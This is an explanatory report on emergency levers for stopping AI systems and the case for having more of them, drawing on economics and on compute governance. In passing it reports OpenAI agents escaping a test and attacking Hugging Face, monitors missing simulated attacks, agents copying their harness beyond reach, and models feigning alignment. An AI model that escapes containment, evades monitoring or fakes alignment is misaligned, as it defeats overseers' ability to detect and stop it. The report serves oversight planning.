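# Dependence on a few fast levers for controlling AI in an emergency, and proposals for more

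## What the fast levers are and who holds them

Emergency control of artificial intelligence means halting or restraining an AI system that has become dangerous. Overseers have only a few quick ways to do this. They can cut users off from a model, shut the model down, or take away the chips, network links or electricity it runs on. Politicians and journalists call any of these a "kill switch", and in 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced bills to require one. The term misleadingly suggests a single device. Powerful systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, so stopping one can require several separate mechanisms, which different organizations control.

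The most serious emergency these measures might have to handle is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Most emergencies would be smaller, such as a criminal using a commercial model to break into networks, or a company's AI agent deleting the company's records.

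### Training, weights and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce them through training, in which a computer repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly. The weights hold the model's abilities, so researchers at RAND, an American research organization, treat their theft as the loss of an AI company's most valuable asset. Running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. "Compute" refers to the chips and calculation that training and inference need.

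Most customers don't have access to the model's weights. The developer keeps the weights in data centers and lets customers send requests over the internet. Another company's software sends these requests through an application programming interface (API), with a key that identifies the account. If the developer disables the key, the software stops receiving answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without a key, so the developer can't cut off access this way.

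Training takes far more compute than inference, so a lever that works on one may not work on the other. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 190 years, so a developer might use 10,000 chips for a week. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which one such chip could do in about 0.2 seconds, although fetching the weights from memory makes it slower in practice. At one byte each, the weights fill 100 gigabytes, which one or two such chips can hold.

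Serving hundreds of millions of people takes whole data centers, but a single working copy of a leading model may need only one full server or several. A copy that small can run without being noticed, unlike a big training run, which draws a great deal of power in a known place.

### Detecting, deciding, acting

In an emergency stop, somebody has to detect the danger, somebody has to decide to intervene, and somebody has to act. Somani and colleagues divide the problem similarly, into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps at every stage. Experts disagree on the best warning signs of a loss of control. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

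OpenAI has put the three steps into a procedure, which it overhauled after its agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is the important part, because staff who are unsure must stop the activity and don't first have to justify stopping it. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

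A lever belongs to the third step and is useless without the first two. Detection is unreliable. Axios also reports a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its monitoring ten times against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Results from such attacks are a poor guide to how often monitoring would miss an everyday fault, but a reasonable guide to how it would perform against a system that tries to avoid detection.

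People can fail to act even when the danger is in plain sight. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, recounts the death of a man who fell on an escalator at a transit station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button.

### Weak levers and constrained levers

A lever is an action an overseer can take that changes an AI system's behavior or development. A fast lever takes effect within minutes to days of the decision to use it. Disabling an API key is fast, but building off switches into chips could take years (The Indian Express, 2026).

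A fast lever may still be weak, meaning that it does not stop enough of the harm even when overseers use it fully. For example, if OpenAI cuts off an agent that depends on one of its models, the agent can keep running because its software can switch to a model from Anthropic, then to one from Google, and finally to a Chinese one, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

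A constrained lever would work, but cost, law, politics or missing access prevents overseers from using it in time or to the extent needed. For example, shutting down a model that thousands of companies have built into their daily operations would stop the model, but it could also disrupt those companies' work overnight. That risk, which Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio raises in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, may keep anyone from giving the order. The remedy depends on whether a lever is constrained or weak, because a law that lets officials pull a weak lever sooner would help very little.

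### Three meanings of "stopping AI"

Public debate tends to conflate three aims: stopping a running model, stopping the training of new models, and denying some users access.

Stopping a running model means ending inference. The weights stay on disk, so the operator can start the model again. Stopping training does nothing to models already in service. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed halting the training of new frontier models for about ten years by having factories produce only chips that run existing models efficiently and are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, set out the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Such a pause would not by itself switch off a dangerous model that people were already using. Company policies can also fail to cover models already in use.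 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, commits the company to halt further development at a certain level of capability, but Perez finds that halting development is the only kind of stopping it addresses.

Denying access is meant to be narrower, since the model keeps running for everyone else, but it can affect more users than intended. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disclosed a US government order that barred only foreign nationals from two models. Every customer lost access because the company could not sort its users by nationality.

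### Six levels of intervention

In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. It describes a series of levels at which an overseer can intervene, from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Every level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, and offers both surgical and blunt actions. Perez similarly maps a running system and lists who typically controls each site. Together, the two accounts suggest six levels.

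| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Suspend one account or API key | Withdraw the model from all customers | The company that serves the model |
| Model | Block one category of requests | End all inference | The company that serves the model, or whoever runs an open-weight copy |
| Software around the model | Revoke the agent's access to one tool | Shut down the server that runs the software | The business that deploys the agent, or its cloud provider |
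| Network | Block one IP address (a number that identifies a connection to the internet) | Cut the connections among many addresses | Internet providers, hosting companies, or the owner of the network under attack |
| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data center | The data center's operator; chip makers and regulators mainly control who can acquire chips |
| Power | Cut the power to one chip or server | Cut the power to a whole data center | The data center's operator or the electric utility |

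A developer has strong control over user access and the model itself as long as the model runs on servers the developer controls. Nearly all AI systems currently run in outside companies' data centers, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, where an operator can disconnect a user or close the facility. A copy on a customer's own machine is harder to shut down, because whoever issues the command needs remote access to the device and the customer must not have disabled the shutdown mechanism. If a model's weights are open or stolen, whoever has a copy controls that copy.

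An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its memory and instructions and carries out its requests. When an agent sends an email, the model only produces the request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Perez concludes that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

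Nguyen is much less hopeful about reaching the harness. He says it is only 20 to 30 lines of code that can sit anywhere on the internet, often on several computers, and he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That goes too far as a general rule, because a business with a decent inventory knows where its agents run and which accounts they use. But his worry is fair for an agent that has copied its harness to unknown machines. Even in ordinary cases, it is unsettled who may shut an agent down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has that authority when the vendor has built the agent into the customer's software.

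The parties that can act on the network may have no connection with the AI industry. The response to the Conficker worm, malicious software that spread from November 2008, gives an idea of what a wide intervention involves. Antivirus vendors, domain registries and registrars, and service providers all had to help contain it, and they did so voluntarily. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

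Chips and power can be the surest places to intervene when an AI runs in a single building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that a local stop might be as easy as pulling a plug. But AI companies spread their work over many data centers, and The Indian Express says these have backup systems to save workloads in an outage. Cutting the power may also corrupt logs that investigators need, and it does not undo messages or payments the system has already sent.

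Export controls let governments restrict who may acquire a chip, but they give no one a way to turn it off later. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that an off signal would be unreliable because it might not reach a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. Petrie therefore proposes putting thousands of small circuits on each chip that would disable it unless they had recently received authorization to continue.

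The right level depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest measures such as filtering IP addresses or restricting API access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and much more coordination. They note that before anyone can give a sensible order, someone has to find out where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them. Someone also has to verify afterward that it worked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the plan must identify which functions have to continue by other means while the system is down.

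Fast levers are often held by someone other than the government or the model's developer. Governments mostly have the power to give orders. US sanctions and export-control law allow the government to forbid an American company to supply a given customer, but the provider has to shut off the access, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The developer controls its own service, while cloud operators, utilities, network companies and the businesses that deploy agents control much of the rest. In Perez's assessment, none of them can stop a whole agentic system alone. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing whose agents they were.

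## Why having few instruments is a risk in itself

Any emergency lever can fail. A developer may find that the dangerous copy of its model runs on somebody else's servers, or a court may suspend an order to shut a system off. An overseer with many other levers can live with one such failure, but an overseer with only two or three may not be able to. That is the basic case for adding levers, and it rests on four premises:

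1. In an emergency, overseers can act quickly through only a few levers.
2. Each of these levers may prove weak or constrained when overseers need it.
3. The levers' failures are linked, so several may fail at once.
4. More levers would lower the expected harm (the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up) at an acceptable cost.

The argument works only if all four conditions hold. If failures were independent, three fairly reliable levers would almost never fail together, and a fourth would add little. If new levers cost too much, depending on a few would be unfortunate but still the best option.

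Much of the theory behind these premises comes from outside AI, from the economists Jan Tinbergen and William Brainard and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate how their results could apply to AI emergencies. AI researchers have, however, written directly about linked failures.

### Fine controls that governments lack

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that developers already have dozens of controls, such as suspending an account or revoking an agent's access to a tool. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds several for businesses that run groups of agents under an orchestrator, an agent that gives work to sub-agents. Shutting down the orchestrator can send a signal that shuts down its sub-agents too. Operators can give every agent a time limit, so that an agent that loses its orchestrator eventually stops by itself.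 They can also cap how many sub-agents run at once and how much computing they use, which limits the damage if some keep going. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to halt a high-risk system safely with a stop button or something similar. Perez explains that the provider has to build this capability, and the business that deploys the system has to make sure people oversee it in practice.

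But governments do not hold these controls. An order to use them works only if the company has built them, understands the order and complies. Few governments seem to have prepared for this. A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores 21 AI policies against eight areas of risk. In 58% of the combinations the policy does not address the risk, and in another 30% it only mentions the risk. In 2% the policy has both substantive provisions and enforcement. Crisis coordination is among eleven narrower topics that the policies barely cover. The scores reflect the wording of AI policies and leave out general emergency powers, so they are better evidence that governments are poorly prepared than that they lack authority.

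These controls also do not reach copies outside the developer's systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even a developer that honestly deleted a model might be unable to prove to another country that no copy remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

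Premise 1 therefore holds, but more narrowly than its supporters sometimes suggest. A company has many levers over an agent on its own servers, while a government has few over a copy running elsewhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that people who work on AI governance typically name compute and security as the main levers for controlling AI. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an eventual international halt to frontier AI development. They think other levers are neglected, such as steering expert researchers toward safer work. That may be worth doing, but it would not help during an emergency.

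### Two goals and one lever

The Dutch economist Tinbergen distinguished between targets, which a policymaker wants to influence, and instruments, which the policymaker controls directly. His rule is that hitting a given number of independent targets requires at least as many independent instruments. This is because each target adds an equation and each instrument adds an unknown, and two equations with one unknown usually have no solution. *Monetary Policy*, a chapter in the textbook *Money, Information and Uncertainty*, concludes that policymakers with more objectives than instruments can do no better than find a good compromise.

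In an AI emergency, overseers usually have at least two targets. They want to stop the hostile activity, and they want to keep the service running for everyone else. Suppose that some customers' agents are attacking other companies through a widely used model. Let *u* be the extent of a general shutdown of the model, and let *v* be the extent of a targeted revocation of the accounts the attackers use. Each runs from 0 (unused) to 1 (fully used). Hostile activity *h* and the service kept *s* both start at 100:

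*h* = 100 − 100*u* − 90*v*

*s* = 100 − 100*u* − 5*v*

The general shutdown stops hostile and legitimate use equally. The revocation stops 90% of the hostile activity and mistakenly stops 5% of the legitimate service. The overseer wants *h* to be at most 5 and *s* to be at least 90.

| Levers used | Hostile activity (*h*) | Service kept (*s*) | Both targets met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | No |
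| General shutdown only, *u* = 0.95 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Targeted revocation only, *v* = 1 | 10 | 95 | No |
| Both, *u* = 0.05 and *v* = 1 | 5 | 90 | Yes |

Neither lever can meet both targets alone, and the two together just manage it.

The levers have to be independent, meaning that they affect the two targets in different proportions. If the revocation cut off as much legitimate service as hostile activity, *h* and *s* would always be equal, and no combination could bring one to 5 while keeping the other at 90. A government that can withdraw a model from all customers, end all inference or cut the power to the data centers has only one lever for these two targets, because each action reduces both in the same proportion.

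A single well-aimed lever can be better than several blunt ones. If the overseer could tolerate hostile activity of 10, the revocation alone would be enough and would preserve 95% of the service. One lever is also enough when the two goals do not conflict. Monetary economists call it a "divine coincidence" when stabilizing inflation also stabilizes output. *Unconventional policy instruments in the New Keynesian model* describes how the coincidence often breaks down, for example when a shock to costs forces the central bank to choose between the two, and how this creates a role for a second instrument. The AI equivalent of a divine coincidence would be a dangerous agent on a machine that nobody needs for anything else, so its operator could simply switch the machine off.

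The example assumes that the two levers' effects add together, which favors the pair. If the general shutdown instead affects at random whatever the revocation has left running, shutting down 5% of the service would remove only half a unit of the remaining hostile activity. To bring *h* down to 5, the overseer would have to shut down half the service, leaving *s* at 47.5. The second lever is worth having only if overseers can aim it at what the first one missed, for instance by closing the one data center where the remaining hostile agents run.

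### Levers with uncertain effects

Tinbergen's rule assumes that policymakers know what effects their instruments have. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) found that when policymakers are uncertain of these effects, they should generally use all the available instruments, even for a single target. His model also supports the more famous advice to use an instrument less when its effect is uncertain.

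Suppose an overseer wants to remove one unit of hostile activity. A lever used at strength *k* removes *k* units on average, but its effect per unit of strength has a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared miss is

(1 − *k*)² + 0.25*k*².

The first term is the shortfall from using the lever at less than full strength, and the second is the uncertainty, which grows as the overseer uses the lever more. The expected squared miss is 0.25 at full strength and falls to 0.20 at the best strength, which is 0.8.

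With a second lever that has the same average effect and uncertainty but independent errors, the best plan is to use each at a strength of about 0.44, which lowers the expected squared miss to 0.11. The miss falls because when one lever does less than expected, the other often makes up for it, just as holding several stocks reduces an investor's risk. A third lever lowers the figure to 0.08 and a fourth to 0.06, so each addition helps less than the one before. The gain also shrinks if the levers tend to fall short together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their effects, two levers leave an expected squared miss of 0.16, and with perfect correlation they leave 0.20, the same as one.

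All this assumes that overseers can adjust how strongly they apply a lever. They can adjust a limit on how many requests an account may send, but they can hardly adjust a power cut.

A more serious objection is that Brainard's measure of loss is symmetric, so stopping one unit too little counts as much as stopping one unit too much. If an AI system could cause mass casualties, stopping too little is far worse, and a rule that weights the two errors equally may lead to too much caution about intervening.

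Bank regulators have a similar problem, since a financial crisis does much more damage than a somewhat overcautious banking system. In a Bank of England working paper, *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty*, Bahaj and Foulis (2016) replaced the symmetric loss with one that penalizes too little stability more than too much. They found that greater uncertainty about a tool can then call for more action, if the asymmetry is large enough and the tool works well enough on average. The effect can be fairly modest. In the example with one lever, if the lever's effects follow a bell curve and Bahaj and Foulis's loss function makes a shortfall of one unit nearly four times as bad as an equal excess, the best strength rises from 0.8 to about 0.9. This is still below the full strength that would be right if the overseer knew the lever's effect exactly.

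Bahaj and Foulis also consider a policymaker who cannot attach probabilities to the dangers and prepares for the worst case. This usually leads to stronger action as well, but the action depends on which worst case the policymaker has in mind. In a deep recession, a policymaker who fears mass unemployment would greatly increase government spending, while one who fears national insolvency would make large cuts. An official who sees signs of a loss of control over AI faces a similar problem. The worst case might be an AI system that escapes, or a response to a false alarm that takes down software hospitals depend on.

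Economists have not settled how far uncertainty should restrain policy. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, used a small model of the Australian economy that runs over many periods. It found that uncertainty about the effects of policy called for somewhat more aggressive action in response to most shocks. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) instead derives a rule under which a policymaker worried about robustness does nothing when the effects are statistically uncertain, though the paper notes that this wastes whatever the data do reveal. In his speech *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy* (2025), Williams, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, treats the question as one of risk management. He argues that policymakers should accept somewhat worse results in ordinary conditions to protect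 against very bad ones. This is a better guide for AI emergencies than a loss function that penalizes errors in either direction equally.

The disagreement is about how hard to pull a lever, and it doesn't affect Brainard's argument for having several. Splitting the same total effort between two equally effective, independent levers leaves the average result unchanged and narrows the range of possible results. That lowers the expected loss under any measure, symmetric or not, in which large misses count disproportionately more than small ones.

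### When a lever reaches its limit

A lever can also work as expected and still run out. Central banks normally stimulate a weak economy by cutting short-term interest rates. Once rates are near zero, the banks can cut them little further, because savers can hold cash instead of accepting a negative return. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. It became a practical problem in the 2008 financial crisis. Daly (2023), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, recalls that central banks lowered rates quickly and carried out several rounds of quantitative easing, which means buying bonds on a large scale to push down long-term rates.

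Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, concluded from this period that policymakers should rely on the instrument whose effects they know best and turn to less certain ones only when they have used the first as fully as possible. This qualifies Brainard's finding that policymakers should generally use every instrument. Williams (2013) applied his rule to the bond purchases that October, saying he did not expect the Federal Reserve to keep using them once interest rates rose above zero, since their effects were much less certain. On either view, the second instrument has to be ready by the time the first runs out. Central banks had months to design and adjust their bond purchases, but overseers of a spreading AI agent might have only hours.

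Even at its maximum, *v* = 1, the targeted revocation in the earlier example leaves a tenth of the hostile activity going. In a real emergency, a developer that has stopped all inference on its own servers can do nothing more with that lever, even if a stolen copy is running elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns more broadly that kill switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, might not work for AI agents. People may struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed, and a rollback is little use against an irreversible action.

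Overseers may also use much less of a lever's range than is technically possible. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the feasibility of an intervention depends on factors including the effort and money it takes, the damage to the organization's reputation, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistaken intervention would do. The people on duty also need the authority to act and the willingness to take the risk. If a company's managers would never agree to switch off more than a fifth of its service, an emergency plan that relies on a full shutdown is unrealistic.

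### Matching responses to incidents

In the 1950s, the English psychiatrist Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator can keep a system's results within bounds only if its responses are varied enough to match the disturbances it faces. In a simple version, there are *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* possible responses, and any given response leads to a different result for each disturbance. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different results below *D*/*R*. With twelve kinds of incident and three responses, at least four different results remain. If only one result is acceptable, the regulator needs twelve responses.

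The best response to one AI incident can be useless against another. For example, suspending a criminal customer's account does nothing to stop someone who has stolen a model's weights from using them.

But the assumption behind Ashby's law often fails for a blunt lever such as a kill switch. Switching a system off stops it whatever has gone wrong, so this one response can cover many kinds of incident, including some that nobody foresaw. This advantage is easy to overlook when arguing for more levers. The law becomes a problem for a kill switch when a stopped system is itself unacceptable or when the switch does not reach every copy.

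A variety of instruments is therefore most useful for incidents that don't justify a full stop, which are likely to be the majority. Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They suggest it could have several levels, differing in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers, so that officials could target it more narrowly. Regulators in other fields do something similar when they move up an enforcement pyramid from warnings to the loss of a license.

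### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose an overseer has three levers, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of emergencies, or one in a thousand.

If half of each lever's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables all three at once, that cause occurs 5% of the time. The chance of losing all three levers is then about 5%, fifty times higher than before. Even if the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each lever's failures, the chance is about 1%. An overseer who tests the levers one by one will not notice the difference, because each lever still fails 10% of the time.

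Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single event that disables several safeguards at once. In 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all of the dozen-plus backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Having that many did not help much because the same wave could flood so many of them.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. They then compare seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. The three that are cheapest to adopt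 share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Six of the seven could fail if a model applied what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai describe this analysis as exploratory, and it rests on their reading of the literature rather than on measured failure rates. It covers ways of making AI safe and does not examine emergency levers, but the same reasoning applies to them.

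Barnett's analysis deals more directly with the levers. He lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and uses a table to show which could cause or worsen others. For instance, if governments lose track of existing AI chips, better methods of training across many small groups of chips become more dangerous, because there is more unmonitored hardware to use them on. Nine of the other fourteen developments could make countries more likely to refuse international inspection, or make such a refusal more damaging. These links are Barnett's judgments too, and they mostly concern the slow loss of control over AI development. They support premise 3 but don't show how likely levers are to fail together on a particular day.

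In a sudden emergency, the most likely reason for all the levers to fail together is probably that nobody notices the emergency. If detection works 90% of the time, adding levers cannot raise the overall chance of success above 90%. Account suspensions, request filters and a shutdown of the developer's servers would also all fail against a copy of the model that nobody knows about.

People can also easily mistake the parts of one lever for several levers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to halt the training of AI models above a certain size. The button depends on technical limits, a system for tracing chips and legal force all working together. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the button would work only about 73% of the time. An overseer would be safer with three separate levers, any one of which was enough.

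Barnett and Scher ask whether there are several independent ways to shut off a data center if that becomes necessary, which is the right practical question for a single site. An operator might list a software command, a network disconnection and a power cut. But if all three go through the same control room and login system, one compromised password could disable them all.

### What more levers would cost

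Premise 4 is the weakest of the four as a general claim, because levers impose a burden even when nobody uses them. Governments can coordinate only so many policies at once, and every new one takes attention away from the rest. The people who supervise AI agents also have limited attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that agents generate so much activity that their human supervisors tire and start to trust the system by default. Adding controls that each raise their own alarms could make that worse. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can also be burdensome enough to defeat the purpose of an agent, since businesses use agents to get work done without supervision.

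A lever can be triggered when it shouldn't be. Barnett and Scher worry that hackers could break into an Off Switch, that officials could use it to seize power illegitimately, or that a misaligned AI could use it to shut down other AI systems. Adding levers increases this risk. If each lever has a 1% chance per year of being triggered by accident or by an attacker, ten independent levers have nearly a 10% chance per year of causing at least one wrongful shutdown. This is a reason to add narrow levers, which do less damage when wrongly triggered, rather than more ways to switch everything off.

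Whether a new lever is worth adding depends mostly on which causes of failure it shares with the existing ones. The three levers in the earlier example fail together about 5% of the time because of a shared cause. Adding a fourth that fails 10% of the time, half of it for the same shared reason, leaves that figure at about 5%. A fourth that also fails 10% of the time but is not affected by the shared cause reduces it to 0.5%, and prevents more than 300 times as many cases in which every lever fails. Even an unaffected lever that fails 30% of the time reduces the figure to 1.5%. Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about alignment research, where they would often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways.

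## Restricting access to compute

Every AI model runs on chips, so a government that controls the chips can restrain a developer that ignores its orders. This matters when the developer is the problem, because the levers it holds all fail then. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, examined five plans for halting dangerous AI, two of them their own. All five need substantial control over compute, whether by tracking chips, monitoring data centers or limiting chip manufacturing.

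But most ways of restricting compute take months or years, and they do far more to prevent the next dangerous model than to stop one that already exists.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, but a chip can be in only one place at a time, and making another takes one of the most complex factories in the world. Barnett notes that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of suppliers provide the special memory these chips need and the lithography machines that print their circuits. Inspectors at the chip factories could count each new chip as it leaves.

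A few companies own most AI chips once they are sold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of the H100, an Nvidia data center chip from 2022.

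Controlling the owners of data centers would cover more compute than controlling only the best-known AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A rule that applied only to them would leave the rest available for others to train models.

Regulators can also write a compute limit into law before a model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors such a limit over tests of a model's dangerous abilities, because those tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. A small model trained on dangerous biology data could be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate.

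### From export licenses to cloud accounts

The US government has used export licenses more than any other compute lever. The Commerce Department sets a level of performance, and companies must apply for a license to ship more powerful chips to certain countries, which the department can refuse. The department imposed these controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts.

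Refusing to export AI chips can stop the next shipment within days, but politics limits the use of this lever. The United States lifted its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after three months. By January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

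To track and consolidate the chips already in use, governments would trace them through sales records and move every cluster above a certain size into registered data centers. They would then send new chips only to those data centers and monitor what runs there. Even with broad agreement, this would probably take years, because it requires passing new laws in many countries and physically moving equipment.

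A training compute threshold can limit the size of a training run. Inspectors who know how many chips a data center has can calculate whether a run there could have exceeded the limit. If 20,000 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 days, they perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run stayed under a limit of 10²⁶. Existing thresholds, such as the one in the EU AI Act, mostly trigger extra scrutiny and do not ban anything. A ban on runs above a threshold could take years to pass, but once in force it could prevent a run from starting.

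Withdrawing cloud service is the fast lever for restricting access to compute, because a provider can disable a customer's account and end its computing jobs in minutes. Governments have only begun to use this approach, with a rule the US Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips.

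Rented chips matter because they make up a large part of what Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and most of that is chips produced by Chinese companies or accessed remotely through the cloud.

Even this rule is too slow for most emergencies. It took effect three days after its release, but data centers already serving restricted customers have 90 days to get a license. The department can act faster against a particular supplier by telling it that it needs a license. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how dangerous its work is, so it doesn't help against an American developer. The rule also formally abolished an earlier control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had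 never enforced that control.

### How governments could lose the lever

Barnett lists fifteen developments that threaten one plan, in which countries would ban training above a compute threshold, gather chips in monitored data centers, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. He sorts the developments into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

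| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Erosion of the threshold | Better algorithms; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
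| Loss of political feasibility | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The development of a dangerous model is at the center of this network. Eight of the other fourteen developments could directly cause it. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and inference is much harder to control because it needs so few chips.

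A failure that is easy to repair can lead to one that is not. Suppose someone finds a way to cheat chip monitoring. Countries stop trusting it and refuse international inspections. Without inspections, limits on research fail. Algorithms then improve until somebody can train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. Barnett rates the first two events as reversible and the last two as almost impossible to reverse, so governments would have to act during the first two.

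Governments may not know when they must act. Barnett finds no clear points of no return, since nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many, or predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. His definition of danger makes the problem harder because it includes models whose only danger is that they could help build a more dangerous successor. The irreversible step could therefore come well before any model does serious damage. He recommends acting early, which is sensible for cheap measures such as counting chips. The argument is weaker for expensive measures, because the same uncertainty means that governments might pay for them years too soon.

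### What happens to a threshold over time

A fixed threshold protects less each year because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* ranging from 3 to 60.

A government might ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because it believes a run that large could produce a dangerous model. The table shows how many operations it would take to train the same model later, and how long that would occupy 750 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second. Under the new US rule, a restricted company can rent roughly that many H100s from a data center, although the assumed speed is high for an H100.

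| Years after the ban | Operations needed, *g* = 3 | Time on 750 chips | Operations needed, *g* = 60 | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 4.2 years | 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 years | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 26 days |
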